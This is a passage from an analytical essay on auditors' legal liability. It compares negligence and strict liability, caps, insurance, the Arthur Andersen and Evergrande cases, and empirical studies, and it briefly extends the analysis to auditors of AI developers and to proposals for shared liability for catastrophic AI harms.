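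| Auditor's effort | Chance of missing the failure | Chance of paying under negligence | Chance of paying under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| High | 30% | 9% | 30% |

Working hard lowers the chance of paying by 40 percentage points under either rule, so both rules give the auditor the same incentive. Strict liability costs the hard-working auditor more than three times as much, though. But if the court couldn't tell the two auditors apart and held each liable half the time, working hard would lower the chance of paying under negligence by only 20 points. The less accurately courts can judge an audit, the stronger the case for strict liability. Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court might not notice, such as assigning the best staff to a difficult client.

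### What people think an audit covers

Strict liability would make auditors pay for failures they never undertook to prevent, so the expectation gap is an objection to it. The gap includes undetected errors, but readers may also take a clean report to mean that the company is healthy or its shares are worth buying, which no auditor promises.

Some of the gap comes from the accounts. Langenbucher notes that accounting principles can leave managers a good deal of discretion that auditors can't fully control. For instance, a bank's managers have to estimate how many borrowers won't repay, and an auditor can reject an absurd estimate but not a merely optimistic one. In such cases the managers could often prevent the loss more cheaply than the auditor.

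Larger damages for negligence don't narrow the gap between what readers expect from an audit and what the standards require, because an auditor that meets the standards owes nothing. Legislators could require auditors to do more, or to explain more plainly what they haven't checked. Strict liability would instead compensate people as though the audit had covered what they thought it did, and clients would pay for that protection through higher fees.

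Cardozo doubted that an average businessman who received a certificate without paying for it would expect more than honesty. He cited no evidence for this, and the facts of the case suggest otherwise. Ultramares had refused to lend without a certified balance sheet, so it was probably counting on the auditors to have checked the figures.

### Strict liability with a limit

In a 2001 article, Partnoy proposed a way to hold auditors strictly liable without making them pay for everything. Like Coffee, he doubts that reputation alone keeps gatekeepers honest. He also thinks lawsuits over whether a gatekeeper took reasonable care are slow and expensive, and encourage gatekeepers to do work that is mainly useful as a defence in court.

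He would abolish that defence. Whenever a company paid damages for securities fraud, after a trial or in a settlement, its auditor would automatically pay a percentage of them. The auditor would choose and publish the percentage in advance, subject to a legal minimum of perhaps 1 to 5 per cent. An auditor that had chosen 10 per cent would owe $10 million if its client paid $100 million. Investors could treat the percentage as a sign of the auditor's confidence, and smaller firms could compete with the dominant ones by offering a higher one. Limiting the auditor's liability to a percentage also answers Kraakman's objection that strict liability would deter gatekeepers too much.

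Coffee agreed that auditors should be strictly liable, but he wanted regulators to base the limit on what the client paid the auditor. He suggested a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue that the auditor had recently received from the client. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, sets out Coffee's objections to the percentage and replies to them:

- The few large audit firms would have little reason to offer more than the minimum. Partnoy answered that they do compete on some things, such as price, and that a published percentage would be easier to compete on than the details of an audit.
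- Investors would ignore the percentage during a stock market bubble. Partnoy replied that it would still be useful at calmer times.
- Managers might prefer an auditor with little at stake, because it would be easier to persuade. Partnoy took this more seriously, and it is his main reason for a legal minimum.
- A percentage of a very large loss could bankrupt an audit firm. Coffee's example was a $50 billion fall in a company's market value, of which 10 per cent would be $5 billion. Partnoy answered that companies usually pay only a fraction of such losses, and that settlements in securities class actions averaged $24.3 million in 2002.

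The two limits produce very different payments. The table below assumes that the auditor pays a 5 per cent share under Partnoy's rule and covers the client's liability up to ten times the audit fee under Coffee's. It uses a fee of $1.3 million, which Partnoy cites as the average in a study of 1,240 US companies.

| What the client owes investors | Auditor pays under Coffee's limit | Auditor pays under Partnoy's 5% |
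|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| $24.3 million (average settlement in 2002) | $13 million | $1.2 million |
| $490 million (largest settlement in 2002) | $13 million | $24.5 million |
| $3.5 billion (the Cendant settlement) | $13 million | $175 million |

Coffee's rule is harsher than Partnoy's when the client owes less than $260 million, and more lenient when it owes more. Large clients pay higher fees, which would raise Coffee's limit in the bottom rows. Partnoy estimated that this limit would have been a few hundred million dollars for Enron.

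Partnoy complained that under Coffee's rule an auditor would pay the same for a fraud that did $100 of harm as for one that did $100 million. The $100 example seems unfair, because Partnoy's own summary describes the multiple of the auditor's revenue as a cap on what the auditor insures, and an insurer doesn't pay out more than the loss. But he is right that once the cap applies, a larger fraud costs the auditor nothing extra. He also expected disputes about what counts as revenue, since auditors would want to exclude as much as possible.

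Coffee's limit is better suited to an auditor's decision to report a problem, because the gain from keeping quiet rises with the fees the auditor hopes to keep. Partnoy's percentage rises with the harm, so it is better suited to the decision to look for problems. But either would be weak on its own. In the example with $1 billion of harm, Partnoy's 5 per cent share is $50 million, and Coffee's limit of ten times the $5.1 million fee is $51 million. With a penalty of about that size, the auditor would spend only about $0.8 million on testing, even if someone traced every miss to it. A $50 million penalty would deter the cover-up in the earlier reporting example only if the chance of exposure was above 20 per cent.

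### When auditors can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones

In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) weighed the incentives liability creates against the damage it may do to the markets gatekeepers serve. If auditors must pay whenever a client commits fraud, they will add the expected cost to their fees. If they can't tell which clients are dishonest, they will charge everyone for the average risk, so honest companies will pay for other companies' fraud.

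Suppose that 100 companies want to sell shares and ten of them are frauds. Each audit costs $1 million to perform, and each fraudulent client also costs its auditor $20 million in expected damages. If auditors spread those damages over all 100 clients, each fee rises by $2 million to $3 million. If 45 of the honest companies would each gain only $2.5 million by selling shares, they will drop out. The frauds expect to gain more and stay. Auditors must then spread the same damages over 55 clients, which raises the fee to about $4.6 million.

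What happens next depends on the other 45 honest companies. If each would gain $5 million, they stay, so the market has lost half its honest companies but still has all its frauds. If each would gain only $4.5 million, they leave too. The auditors then know that every remaining client is a fraud, and will charge each one at least $21 million or refuse them all. But if every honest company had stood to gain more than $3 million, none would have left, and the only effect would have been a higher fee. Langenbucher's account of Hamdani's argument lists the same three possibilities: honest companies leave while wrongdoers stay, the market unravels, or nothing much changes.

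The most doubtful premise is that auditors can't tell which clients are riskier, since judging this is a large part of their job. Partnoy argued that auditors who can't prove a fraud may still notice signs of one and charge more or accept less of the risk. His example is Ernst & Young, which received warnings about an accounting scheme at the US healthcare company HealthSouth nearly a year before it came to light. The firm's partners couldn't confirm the scheme, but the warnings would have helped them estimate what they might have to pay. He added that Coffee's limit would make it harder to price such risks, because charging a suspect client more would also raise the auditor's potential liability.

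This answers Hamdani's point about honest companies, but it creates a different problem. An auditor that suspects fraud can raise its fee, as an insurer would, when the public wants it to investigate further or refuse to sign. Strict liability gives the auditor a reason to investigate or refuse only if that is cheaper than insuring the fraud, and insuring it could be cheaper if the percentage is small enough.

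A negligence rule reduces the problem Hamdani described, because a careful auditor doesn't have to pay for a fraud it couldn't have found. Langenbucher notes that Hamdani regards negligence as the best rule if regulators are perfectly informed, but real regulators aren't, so judging an audit after the event remains difficult.

### Testing the rules in a laboratory

Governments seldom change one liability rule at a time, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a failed auditor missed a problem or hid it. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can change a single rule and see what the auditor knew. Participants, usually university students, typically play managers, auditors and investors for small sums of money. The auditor can pay for a better chance of discovering that an investment is bad, and loses money if it approves one that fails. Yu compares the laboratory to a "wind tunnel" for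 testing legal rules. Such experiments can show whether people respond to a rule as a theory predicts, but not how much a real audit firm would respond, because the participants have no professional training, no partners to check their work and no careers at stake.

*Negligence Versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (Dopuch and King, 1990), an early version of work that the pair published in 1992, compared the two liability rules in a laboratory experiment. *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability* (King and Schwartz, 2000) tested each rule with two measures of damages, for four treatments in all. Investors recovered either their actual losses or an amount that didn't depend on how much they had invested.

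The measure of damages matters because investors who can recover everything they lose have little reason to be cautious, and may put too much money into bad projects. In a model Rachel Schwartz published in 1997, strict liability led to the best levels of both audit effort and investment, provided that damages didn't depend on the amount invested. Most of the experimental results fit the direction the model predicted, but participants' choices differed from the exact amounts. When strict liability was combined with damages for actual losses, the auditors were best at guessing what investors would do but least likely to choose the best response to their own guesses. King and Schwartz concluded that noneconomic factors probably influenced them. If so, a legislature that set damages by formula could move audit effort in the right direction and still not get the level it wanted.

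*Legal Penalties and Audit Quality* (King and Schwartz, 1999), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found that after a penalty, participants sometimes worked harder and sometimes less hard. Economic theory predicts no change after a penalty that auditors expected, because they already allow for occasional penalties when they decide how hard to work. The changes were larger soon after a penalty and became smaller as more rounds passed without one. Real audit firms have lawyers and remember past penalties for a long time, so their reactions may be steadier, but the result is a reason to doubt that one large judgment will keep auditors careful for years.

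Rare, enormous penalties were also less effective in a more direct test. *How Auditor Legal Liability Influences the Detection and Frequency* summarises experiments published by Burton and colleagues in 2011. They compared two systems with the same average penalty, only one of which could produce extreme penalties. Auditors worked harder to detect fraud, and their clients committed less of it, under the system without extreme penalties. A person who cares only about averages would treat the two systems alike, just as they would a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $100.

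This result counts against the theory that larger damages can make up for a small chance of being caught. It also matters because actual litigation looks more like the system that worked worse. In Partnoy's figures for 2002, half of all securities class action settlements were for $6.8 million or less, while the largest was $490 million. Companies paid those sums, and auditors' payments may follow a different pattern, but an audit firm that loses a case like Colonial Bank pays far more than most defendants do.

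Another experiment, reported in *A Reexamination of Behavior in Experimental Audit Markets*, isolated the decision to conceal a bad outcome. Participants who had already seen one could report it truthfully or call it a good one and profit at investors' expense. Surprisingly, those with higher scores for moral reasoning were more likely to misreport. The difference between high and low scorers shrank as penalties rose, which suggests that personal ethics matter less when penalties are high. Students are more convincing stand-ins for auditors here than in experiments about detecting fraud, because misreporting something you have already seen takes no professional skill.

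## What if the damage is larger than the auditor can pay?

Damages deter an auditor only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident. That person loses $30,000 whether a court awards the victim $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger award deters no more than the smaller one. Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause is judgment-proof. They have too little reason to be careful, and they take on too many risky activities. For example, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than it has.

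In the earlier reporting example, an auditor gained $10 million by hiding a problem, and damages had to exceed $100 million to deter it if the chance of exposure was 10 per cent. Now suppose the auditor has only $40 million. Its expected loss is 10 per cent of $40 million, or $4 million, so it still gains by hiding the problem. Raising the damages from $100 million to $10 billion would make no difference, because the auditor cannot lose more than it has. To deter it, a government would have to raise the chance of exposure above 25 per cent, the point at which the expected loss equals the $10 million gain.

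A lack of money also affects how hard an auditor looks. In the earlier example about testing, a missed defect did $1 billion of harm and the best amount to spend on the audit was $5.1 million. If someone traces every miss to the auditor, its spending depends on its assets:

| Auditor's assets | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
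| $500 million | $4.1 million | $5.1 million |
| $100 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| $40 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $25 million | nothing | nothing |

Shavell showed that the problem is milder under negligence, because an auditor that takes enough care avoids liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. In this example, a negligence rule leads any firm with more than about $370 million to take enough care. A poorer firm saves money by doing less work and risking bankruptcy.

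*Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models an audit market in which the fee depends partly on the information in the audit and partly on the value of the right to claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit was substandard. *Audit Quality and Auditor Size* (Lennox, 1999) traces the "deep pockets" hypothesis to this work. The hypothesis is that large auditors are more accurate because they have more to lose in court. Several studies have found that large auditors are more accurate, but DeAngelo's argument about reputation predicts the same pattern, so this finding alone can't show whether the threat of lawsuits or the threat of a lost reputation is responsible.

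Auditors can also protect some of their wealth from lawsuits. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicted that if auditors could limit their liability by forming companies, the wealthiest would do so and then withdraw wealth from them. In June 2026, some PwC partners were considering how to shield their assets from the consequences of a client's collapse, according to Luo, Liu and Wong (2026), in *China Evergrande's Liquidation Prompts Some PwC Partners to Weigh Shielding Assets*. The threat of larger damages can therefore reduce the money available to pay those damages.

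### Insurance and indemnities

Professional liability insurance pays the damages an auditor owes, up to a limit, so victims can recover more than the auditor owns. But it can weaken the auditor's incentives. Suppose the firm with $40 million buys $100 million of cover and has to pay the first $5 million of any claim itself. The firm's expected cost of hiding the problem falls from $4 million to $500,000.

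The insurer could refuse to pay for deliberate concealment. The auditor would then have its own $40 million at risk again, but the victims of a cover-up couldn't claim on the policy. For careless mistakes, the insurer can instead charge careful auditors less. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows how this can make insurance better than no insurance. A person with $100,000 who reduces the chance of a large accident by 0.1 percentage points saves $100 in expected damages. With $500,000 of insurance, the same precaution, if the insurer can see it, should lower the premium by $500.

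If an insurer can't see how much care customers take, it can't reward them for being careful, and insurance makes them less careful. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but it has more trouble judging how well a power company trains its operators. Similarly, an auditor's insurer can check that a second partner reviews every audit, but not whether that partner thinks hard about the answers.

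Poorer firms also have little reason to buy enough insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. A law can require insurance, but Shavell found that if insurers can't observe how careful people are, such a law may leave people less careful than if they had only their own assets at stake.

Small and medium-sized audit firms commonly buy ordinary professional insurance. *Cataclysmic Liability Risk Among Big Four Auditors* (Talley, 2006) reports that the largest firms have mostly insured themselves since the late 1980s, often through insurance companies they own. Self-insurance preserves their incentive to audit carefully, since they ultimately pay their own claims, but it adds little outside money for victims.

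In its 2006 plan *Auditing*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave top priority to helping the profession become insurable. It argued that auditors' legal risks were too uncertain for insurers to cover. Talley examined past settlements and was not convinced. A few were enormous, but private insurers could in principle handle the overall pattern by pooling the risks. Insurers may have stayed away for more ordinary reasons, such as the difficulty of observing how careful auditors are or the fear that the worst firms would be the most eager to buy coverage.

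An auditor can also use its contract to pass the risk to its client. The client may agree to indemnify the auditor (pay the damages the auditor owes to others) or to cap what the auditor owes the client. Talley reports that such terms were becoming more common in the United States, and that federal banking regulators warned about them in 2006. The US securities regulator considers an auditor not independent if its client has agreed to protect it from the consequences of its own negligence. The regulator objects even to an indemnity that applies only when the client's managers knowingly lied to the auditor.

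An indemnity is worth most to the auditor while the client is solvent. If investors sue over a misstatement at a healthy company, the company pays, and its current shareholders bear the cost of the auditor's mistake. After a collapse, the indemnity is nearly worthless because the client has no money. A cap is then more useful to the auditor, because a liquidator who sues on the company's behalf may be bound by the contract the company signed.

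### The end of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen collapsed because of a criminal case, not because of damages it couldn't pay. US prosecutors charged the firm in 2002 after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. Talley calls such a conviction a "regulatory death penalty" because the firm loses its right to practise. A criminal charge can also drive away clients and staff before the trial. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but the firm had already lost its business.

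Most of Andersen's employees soon found other jobs. Deloitte alone took on 299 partners and 2,255 staff from practices that moved as a group. But retired partners lost their pensions, and some new partners still owed as much as $250,000 they had borrowed to buy into the firm. One partner who was about to retire after 20 years lost $3 million. The threat of such losses gives partners a strong reason to watch one another, but the retired and the newest partners, who suffered most at Andersen, are in a poor position to do so.

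Andersen's clients mostly moved to the four remaining large firms. US competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. This measure rose from below 1,000 to 1,287 for the audit market. Talley calculated that losing another large firm would take it well past 1,800, the level above which the authorities at the time considered a market highly concentrated. A large company that uses one of the four firms as its auditor and another as its consultant has only two others to switch to, and might have only one if another firm failed.

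This concentration makes it harder to threaten the firms that remain. In 2005 the US government decided not to indict KPMG for crimes the firm had admitted. Cunningham (2006) warns in *Too Big to Fail* that large audit firms may conclude that the authorities won't risk destroying them, and so become less careful. Also in 2005, McDonough, the audit regulator's chairman, was asked what the authorities would do if another global audit network failed. He answered, "None of us has a clue", according to Peterson, a commentator on the industry. The harshest penalty the authorities will impose on the largest firms may therefore be less than those firms could pay.

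### How likely is a ruinous claim?

Private investors have less reason to hold back, so a lawsuit could still destroy a large audit firm. The firm could collapse before it ran out of money, because much of its value lies in partners who can leave. In Talley's model, a senior partner can stay and lose a share of the firm's income to the people who won the lawsuit, or move to a rival, which means giving up a pension and spending a year looking for work. Using rough guesses for several of the figures, Talley estimated that a claim of between $454 million and $2.15 billion would make the partners of a large US firm leave.

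To work out how often such claims might arise, Talley used US securities class actions from 1994 to 2005. Investors had named one of the largest auditors in 132 of 2,016 cases. A typical payment was about $13 million, but a few were far larger. If the stock market is about as volatile as its average since 1950, the chance that at least one of the four large firms fails is as follows:

| Claims that would break the firm | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
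|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 22% | 70% |
| $500 million | 6.5% | 29% |
| $1 billion | 1.6% | 8% |
| $2 billion | 0.3% | 2% |

These estimates leave out legal costs, lost reputation and every other kind of lawsuit, so the true risk could be higher. It could also be lower, because the estimates don't account for how auditors can raise fees, drop risky clients and do better work.

All four firms are still in business 20 years later. On Talley's one-year figures, the chance of this would have been below 1 per cent if claims of $250 million could break a firm, about 26 per cent at $500 million and about 72 per cent at $1 billion. The table's $250 million row was therefore probably wrong. *The Potential for Catastrophic Auditor Litigation* (2013) uses better data, drawn from what audit firms had disclosed about their settlements, legal costs and finances. It estimates that the likelihood of a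 catastrophic claim against one of the four firms is low in absolute terms.

### Should the law cap what auditors owe?

Audit firms have long lobbied for limits on their liability. In a 2006 study for the European Commission, the consultancy London Economics concluded that a claim could well bring down one of the Big Four audit firms. According to The CFO's *If the Big Four become Three* (2006), London Economics supported some kind of limit but did not recommend a particular one. Belgium, Germany and Slovenia already had fixed caps.

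The main argument for a cap is that companies need enough auditors to choose from. A cap protects existing firms and could encourage smaller ones to compete for large clients, since one mistake would no longer ruin them. It might also attract outside insurers by limiting the largest claims. Pritchard goes further, arguing that reducing auditors' liability in some areas could keep accounts as accurate at lower cost, or even make them more accurate.

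The laboratory experiments by Burton and colleagues offer some support for removing extreme penalties, but they kept the average penalty the same. A cap alone lowers the average because it removes extreme penalties without replacing them. To copy the system that worked better in the experiments, legislators would also have to make auditors pay moderate damages more often.

A cap also makes a rich auditor behave like a poor one. In the testing example, a firm with $1 billion in assets and a $25 million cap would have no more reason to test than a firm with only $25 million in assets. The size of this effect depends on the level of the cap. If a claim of $1 billion would destroy the firm anyway, a cap of $900 million weakens deterrence only slightly and may save the firm. Germany's €16 million cap for ordinary negligence is much too low to justify on that ground. That cap harms honest reporting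 less than careful testing, because it doesn't protect an auditor that knowingly hides a problem.

### The claims over Evergrande

The largest corporate claim in Hong Kong's history concerns the Chinese property developer Evergrande, which PwC's Hong Kong firm audited from its stock market listing in 2009 until January 2023. Hong Kong's securities regulator says that Evergrande recorded sales of homes before it had finished them and handed them over. This added RMB 213.9 billion to its revenue in 2019 and RMB 350.2 billion in 2020, or 45 and 69 per cent of the revenue it reported. Evergrande actually made a loss in both years.

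Hong Kong's securities regulator accused PwC Hong Kong of both kinds of audit failure, according to the Chinese news report *恒大清盘人不满普华永道与香港证监会达成10亿港元和解* (李, 2026). It said the firm had not inspected building sites effectively and had gone along with Evergrande's managers when they manipulated the site visits and the samples the auditors tested. PwC Hong Kong has not admitted the allegations. In April 2026 it agreed to set aside HK$1 billion (about $128 million) to compensate independent minority shareholders, and the regulator promised no further action if the firm kept to the agreement.

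Evergrande's liquidators, who are trying to recover money for its creditors, are seeking far more from PwC's firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, about RMB 57.9 billion, or $8.6 billion (China Economic Review, *PwC to face trial relating to Evergrande collapse*, 2026). That is four times Talley's highest estimate of what would put a large US firm out of business in 2006. In June 2026 the liquidators asked a court to cancel the regulator's agreement, arguing that it unlawfully put shareholders ahead of creditors and leaves creditors HK$1 billion worse off (Yiu, *China Evergrande liquidators seek judicial review of SFC agreement with PwC HK*, 2026). If PwC Hong Kong could pay everyone in full, compensating the shareholders would not leave less for the creditors.

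The liquidators are also trying to reach money outside the two Chinese firms. Global audit networks consist of separate national firms, so a claim against one normally can't reach the others' assets. The liquidators have claimed RMB 38.1 billion of the total from PwC International, which coordinates the network, arguing that it had the power to control its members. In August 2026 a Hong Kong judge refused to drop PwC International from the case and said it owed Evergrande a duty of care. The claim was then heading for trial. If the liquidators win, the people who run audit networks will have a stronger reason to supervise their national firms.

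The recent collapse of the hospital group NMC Health involved losses on a similar scale to Evergrande's. *Abu Dhabi court finds NMC Health founder Dr BR Shetty liable* (Paul, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court found B. R. Shetty liable in a case involving $5.39 billion, and found that he had knowingly taken part in an eight-year fraud. The ruling concerned Shetty, not NMC's auditor, but an auditor that had to pay for a loss of that size could well go bankrupt.

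### Losses that nobody could pay

Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a catastrophe involving AI could cost as much or more. No court could collect that much from any private party, and after the worst catastrophes the courts might not be working.

Suppose an auditor worth $1 billion examines an AI developer. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that the developer's system has a flaw that would do $1 trillion of harm, and each $1 million of testing halves the chance of missing it. For society, the best amount to spend on testing is about $9.4 million. But even if the auditor does no testing, its expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than $1 billion. The first $1 million of testing would save it only $500,000, so it would do none, whether the damages were $1 billion or $1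 trillion.

Requiring developers to buy insurance would make more money available to pay claims. Weil favours this, but accepts that for extreme catastrophes insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better protection against model theft, reduce the risk of catastrophe too. If so, liability for damages that an auditor can afford may still do some good, provided that small and large failures have the same causes. An auditor worried only about common claims would have little reason to check whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon, because that failure might not lead to any small claims before it caused a catastrophe.

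### Making the threat reach further

One possible remedy is to require auditors to hold a minimum amount of capital. With $100 million, the firm in the reporting example would have about enough to lose. But Shavell points out that a minimum also keeps out people whose work would be worth more than its risks and who could pay for the average harm they cause, but not the worst case. The best minimum is therefore lower than the greatest possible harm. In auditing, a high minimum would exclude many small firms from a market that already has too few large ones. The rule would also have to stop owners from withdrawing the money after the firm qualified.

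Another remedy is to extend liability to someone richer who can control the auditor, as Evergrande's liquidators are trying to do. Criminal penalties can also deter people who have no money left to lose, though trials and prisons are costly. Regulators can instead require particular tests, but they have to know which tests are needed.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when an AI developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, its competitors cover the rest, with riskier firms paying more. A formula could estimate each firm's riskiness from factors such as the computing power it uses and its revenue from AI. Since each developer could lose money through a rival's mistake, it would have a reason to monitor its rivals and share safety tools with them. Weil supports the idea and compares it to a US law under which the operators of all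 licensed nuclear reactors can owe money after an accident at any one of them.

Developers may be less careful if others pay for their mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible firm has used up its own money. That firm would lose as much as it does under current law, so its incentives would be no weaker. Friedman also considers making the others pay sooner, because bankruptcy might remove the developer best able to prevent further harm or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. The responsible firm could then repay the others over time.

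Friedman designed the scheme for developers, and it would work less well for auditors. If the four large audit firms had to cover one another's unpaid damages, each would have a reason to object when another took on a reckless client. But a claim large enough to ruin one firm could also weaken the other three just when companies needed them most. Their combined wealth would also be tiny compared with a loss of $16 trillion. And sharing damages doesn't help if nobody can win the original lawsuit, because, as Friedman acknowledges, firms that are rarely liable for their own mistakes have little reason to worry about their rivals' mistakes.

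Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a developer's conduct nearly caused a catastrophe. Suppose careless developers have 99 near misses for every catastrophe that does $100 billion of harm. If the developer responsible for each near miss paid about $1 billion in punitive damages, the payments would roughly equal the harm from the catastrophe. Each payment might be small enough for a large developer to make, and most would come before the catastrophe. But judges would have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster.

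A legislature could apply the same idea to auditors by penalising those that approve a dangerous system even if someone discovers the danger before it does any harm. Penalties would then be more frequent without being larger, as they must be to deter a firm with few assets. If the chance of paying rose above 25 per cent, the auditor with $40 million would lose money on average by hiding the problem. However, punitive damages for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to conceal them. An auditor that reported a near miss could expose its client to a $1 billion penalty, so the client would press it much harder to stay silent.

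## Did financial audits get better or worse when liability changed?

Legislators and judges have raised and lowered auditors' liability several times since the early 1990s. Researchers can compare audits before and after each change, or auditors it affected with auditors it didn't. The auditors in these studies are professionals with real clients, unlike the students in most laboratory experiments. They usually gave more warnings when their liability rose and fewer when it fell. It is much less certain that their audits became more accurate, and the largest study found no change in quality.

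### Measuring quality from the outside

Outsiders can't see whether an auditor found a serious problem or kept quiet about one. They see the published report, the accounts and perhaps the fee, so researchers have to infer audit quality from these.

Many studies count going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a client may not survive. Clients usually dislike these warnings, and what later happens to the client gives a rough check on whether the auditor was right. But auditors consider them only for companies in trouble, so they reflect a small part of auditors' work. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of going-concern opinions across US states, also points out that a failing client is unlikely to pay much in future fees, so its auditor gives up little by warning about it. This more serious problem makes the opinions a poor test of whether an auditor would stand up to a client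 worth keeping.

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. It is stronger evidence of a bad audit, because the auditor usually approved the accounts that turned out to be wrong. But companies restate only the errors that someone notices, so restatements can fall when regulators look less hard, even if audits stay the same. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) notes that after the 2008 financial crisis the US securities regulator concentrated on cases arising from the crisis and investigated accounting fraud less often.

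Other studies look for signs that managers have manipulated profits by using accruals, the part of profit that doesn't come from cash received or paid that year. If a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in January, the sale raises this year's profit but next year's cash. Researchers estimate the accruals they would expect from a company's growth and assets, and treat the rest as abnormal:

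abnormal accruals = actual accruals − expected accruals

Large positive abnormal accruals may mean that managers recorded sales too early or put off recording losses, and that the auditor let them. Or the business may have changed in a way the estimate doesn't capture. An auditor that makes its client understate profits looks strict on this measure, although the accounts are still wrong.

Audit fees are even harder to interpret. An auditor facing more liability may charge more because it does more work, or because it does the same work but expects to pay more damages.

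### The US reform of 1995

In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which made it harder for investors to win money from auditors. Investors alleging fraud must now state specific facts supporting a "strong inference" that the auditor meant to deceive or was reckless. They must do this before they can demand the auditor's internal documents, which are often the best evidence of what it knew. The Act also limited most auditors' liability to their own share of the damage.

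Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, examined audit reports on 383 public companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. They controlled for each company's size, its financial stress, whether it had defaulted on its debts, and how long the audit report and the bankruptcy filing took. Auditors were less likely to have given a going-concern warning after the Reform Act than before it. Because every company went bankrupt, each missing warning meant that the auditor hadn't flagged a coming bankruptcy.

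The fall came among companies with low levels of financial stress, according to *Research Summary 18* (Geiger, 2001), a short account of the study for practising accountants. Auditors had more discretion over these companies, so a change in incentives should matter most there. Few auditors would give a clean report to a company that had plainly run out of money, whatever the law on damages. The Act also turned the profession's own standard on going-concern reporting into law, so one might have expected more warnings.

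Geiger and Raghunandan then looked at companies under financial stress, whether or not they later failed. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (2002) compared reports on 1,871 such companies from three periods. Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, which fits the timing of the Act, and less likely still in 1999–2000. In 1998 Congress closed a way around the Act by barring most securities fraud class actions under state law, which may have reduced auditors' exposure further. Auditors may also have needed a few years to learn how judges would apply the Act, or something else may have made them more lenient.

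Lee and Mande reported in 2003 that abnormal accruals rose among the largest audit firms' clients after the 1995 Act, another sign of leniency. But Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, point out that studies of the Act have no comparison group of audit firms whose liability stayed the same. Auditors' liability had also changed in 1994, when the major US firms became limited liability partnerships, which protected many partners' personal wealth, and the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue auditors merely for helping a client commit fraud.

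These overlaps make it hard to isolate the Act's effect, but they matter less for testing whether liability exposure affects auditors, since all three changes reduced it. The stock market boom and the growth of consulting are more serious alternative explanations, because either could have made auditors more lenient even if the law had stayed the same.

Auditors soon became more cautious again, although the Act remained in force. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, studied 226 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Auditors were more likely to have warned about these companies in reports issued after December 2001, when Enron filed for bankruptcy. Journalists and legislators were then scrutinising the profession, and Congress created a new audit regulator in 2002. Fear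 of lawsuits may have contributed, but so may fear of publicity or punishment by the new regulator.

### Stricter and looser law within the United States

Researchers can compare two liability rules without waiting for a reform by studying companies that sell shares to the public for the first time. The audited accounts a company publishes for the sale come under the Securities Act of 1933, while its later annual audits usually come under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which exposes auditors to less liability.

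*Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) found that accruals were negative in accounts audited before a share sale, and lower than in accounts audited afterwards. Managers about to sell shares have a reason to make profits look higher, so this finding fits the theory that auditors resist them more firmly when the law is stricter, as it is before a sale.

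But going public changes much else about a company. It brings in cash and new investors to please, and the banks and lawyers who handle the share sale also check the accounts. Any of these could explain some of the difference in accruals. Lower accruals also show only that the accounts were more cautious, so the comparison is better evidence that auditors restrained optimism than that they got the figures right. Fees are hard to compare too, because the sale itself requires extra work from the auditor.

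Some US states still follow something close to Cardozo's rule in *Ultramares*, while others let more outsiders sue a careless auditor. States also differ in whether an auditor can end up paying other wrongdoers' share of the damages. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, classified states by both differences and found that auditors were more likely to give going-concern warnings to distressed clients from high-liability states than to those from low-liability states.

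States with different liability rules may also have different industries, lenders and judges, so Anantharaman and colleagues also studied two abrupt changes in auditors' liability to third parties. A state's industries and lenders are unlikely to change overnight when its law does, which makes a sudden change a fairer test of liability's effect than a permanent difference between states. However, state law creates only part of an auditor's legal risk. Honigsberg and colleagues note that shareholders sue auditors almost entirely under federal law, so state rules probably matter most for claims by lenders and other creditors.

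Insurers are a useful test of state law because they must estimate how much they will eventually pay on claims, and an insurer that sets aside too little looks more profitable than it is. In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini examined 3,107 of these estimates, made by private insurers between 1993 and 2004. They expected auditors to insist on more cautious estimates where outsiders could sue more easily for negligence, and concluded that state liability standards did affect auditors' behaviour. But because an insurer can also set aside too much, more cautious estimates are more accurate only if the earlier ones were too low.

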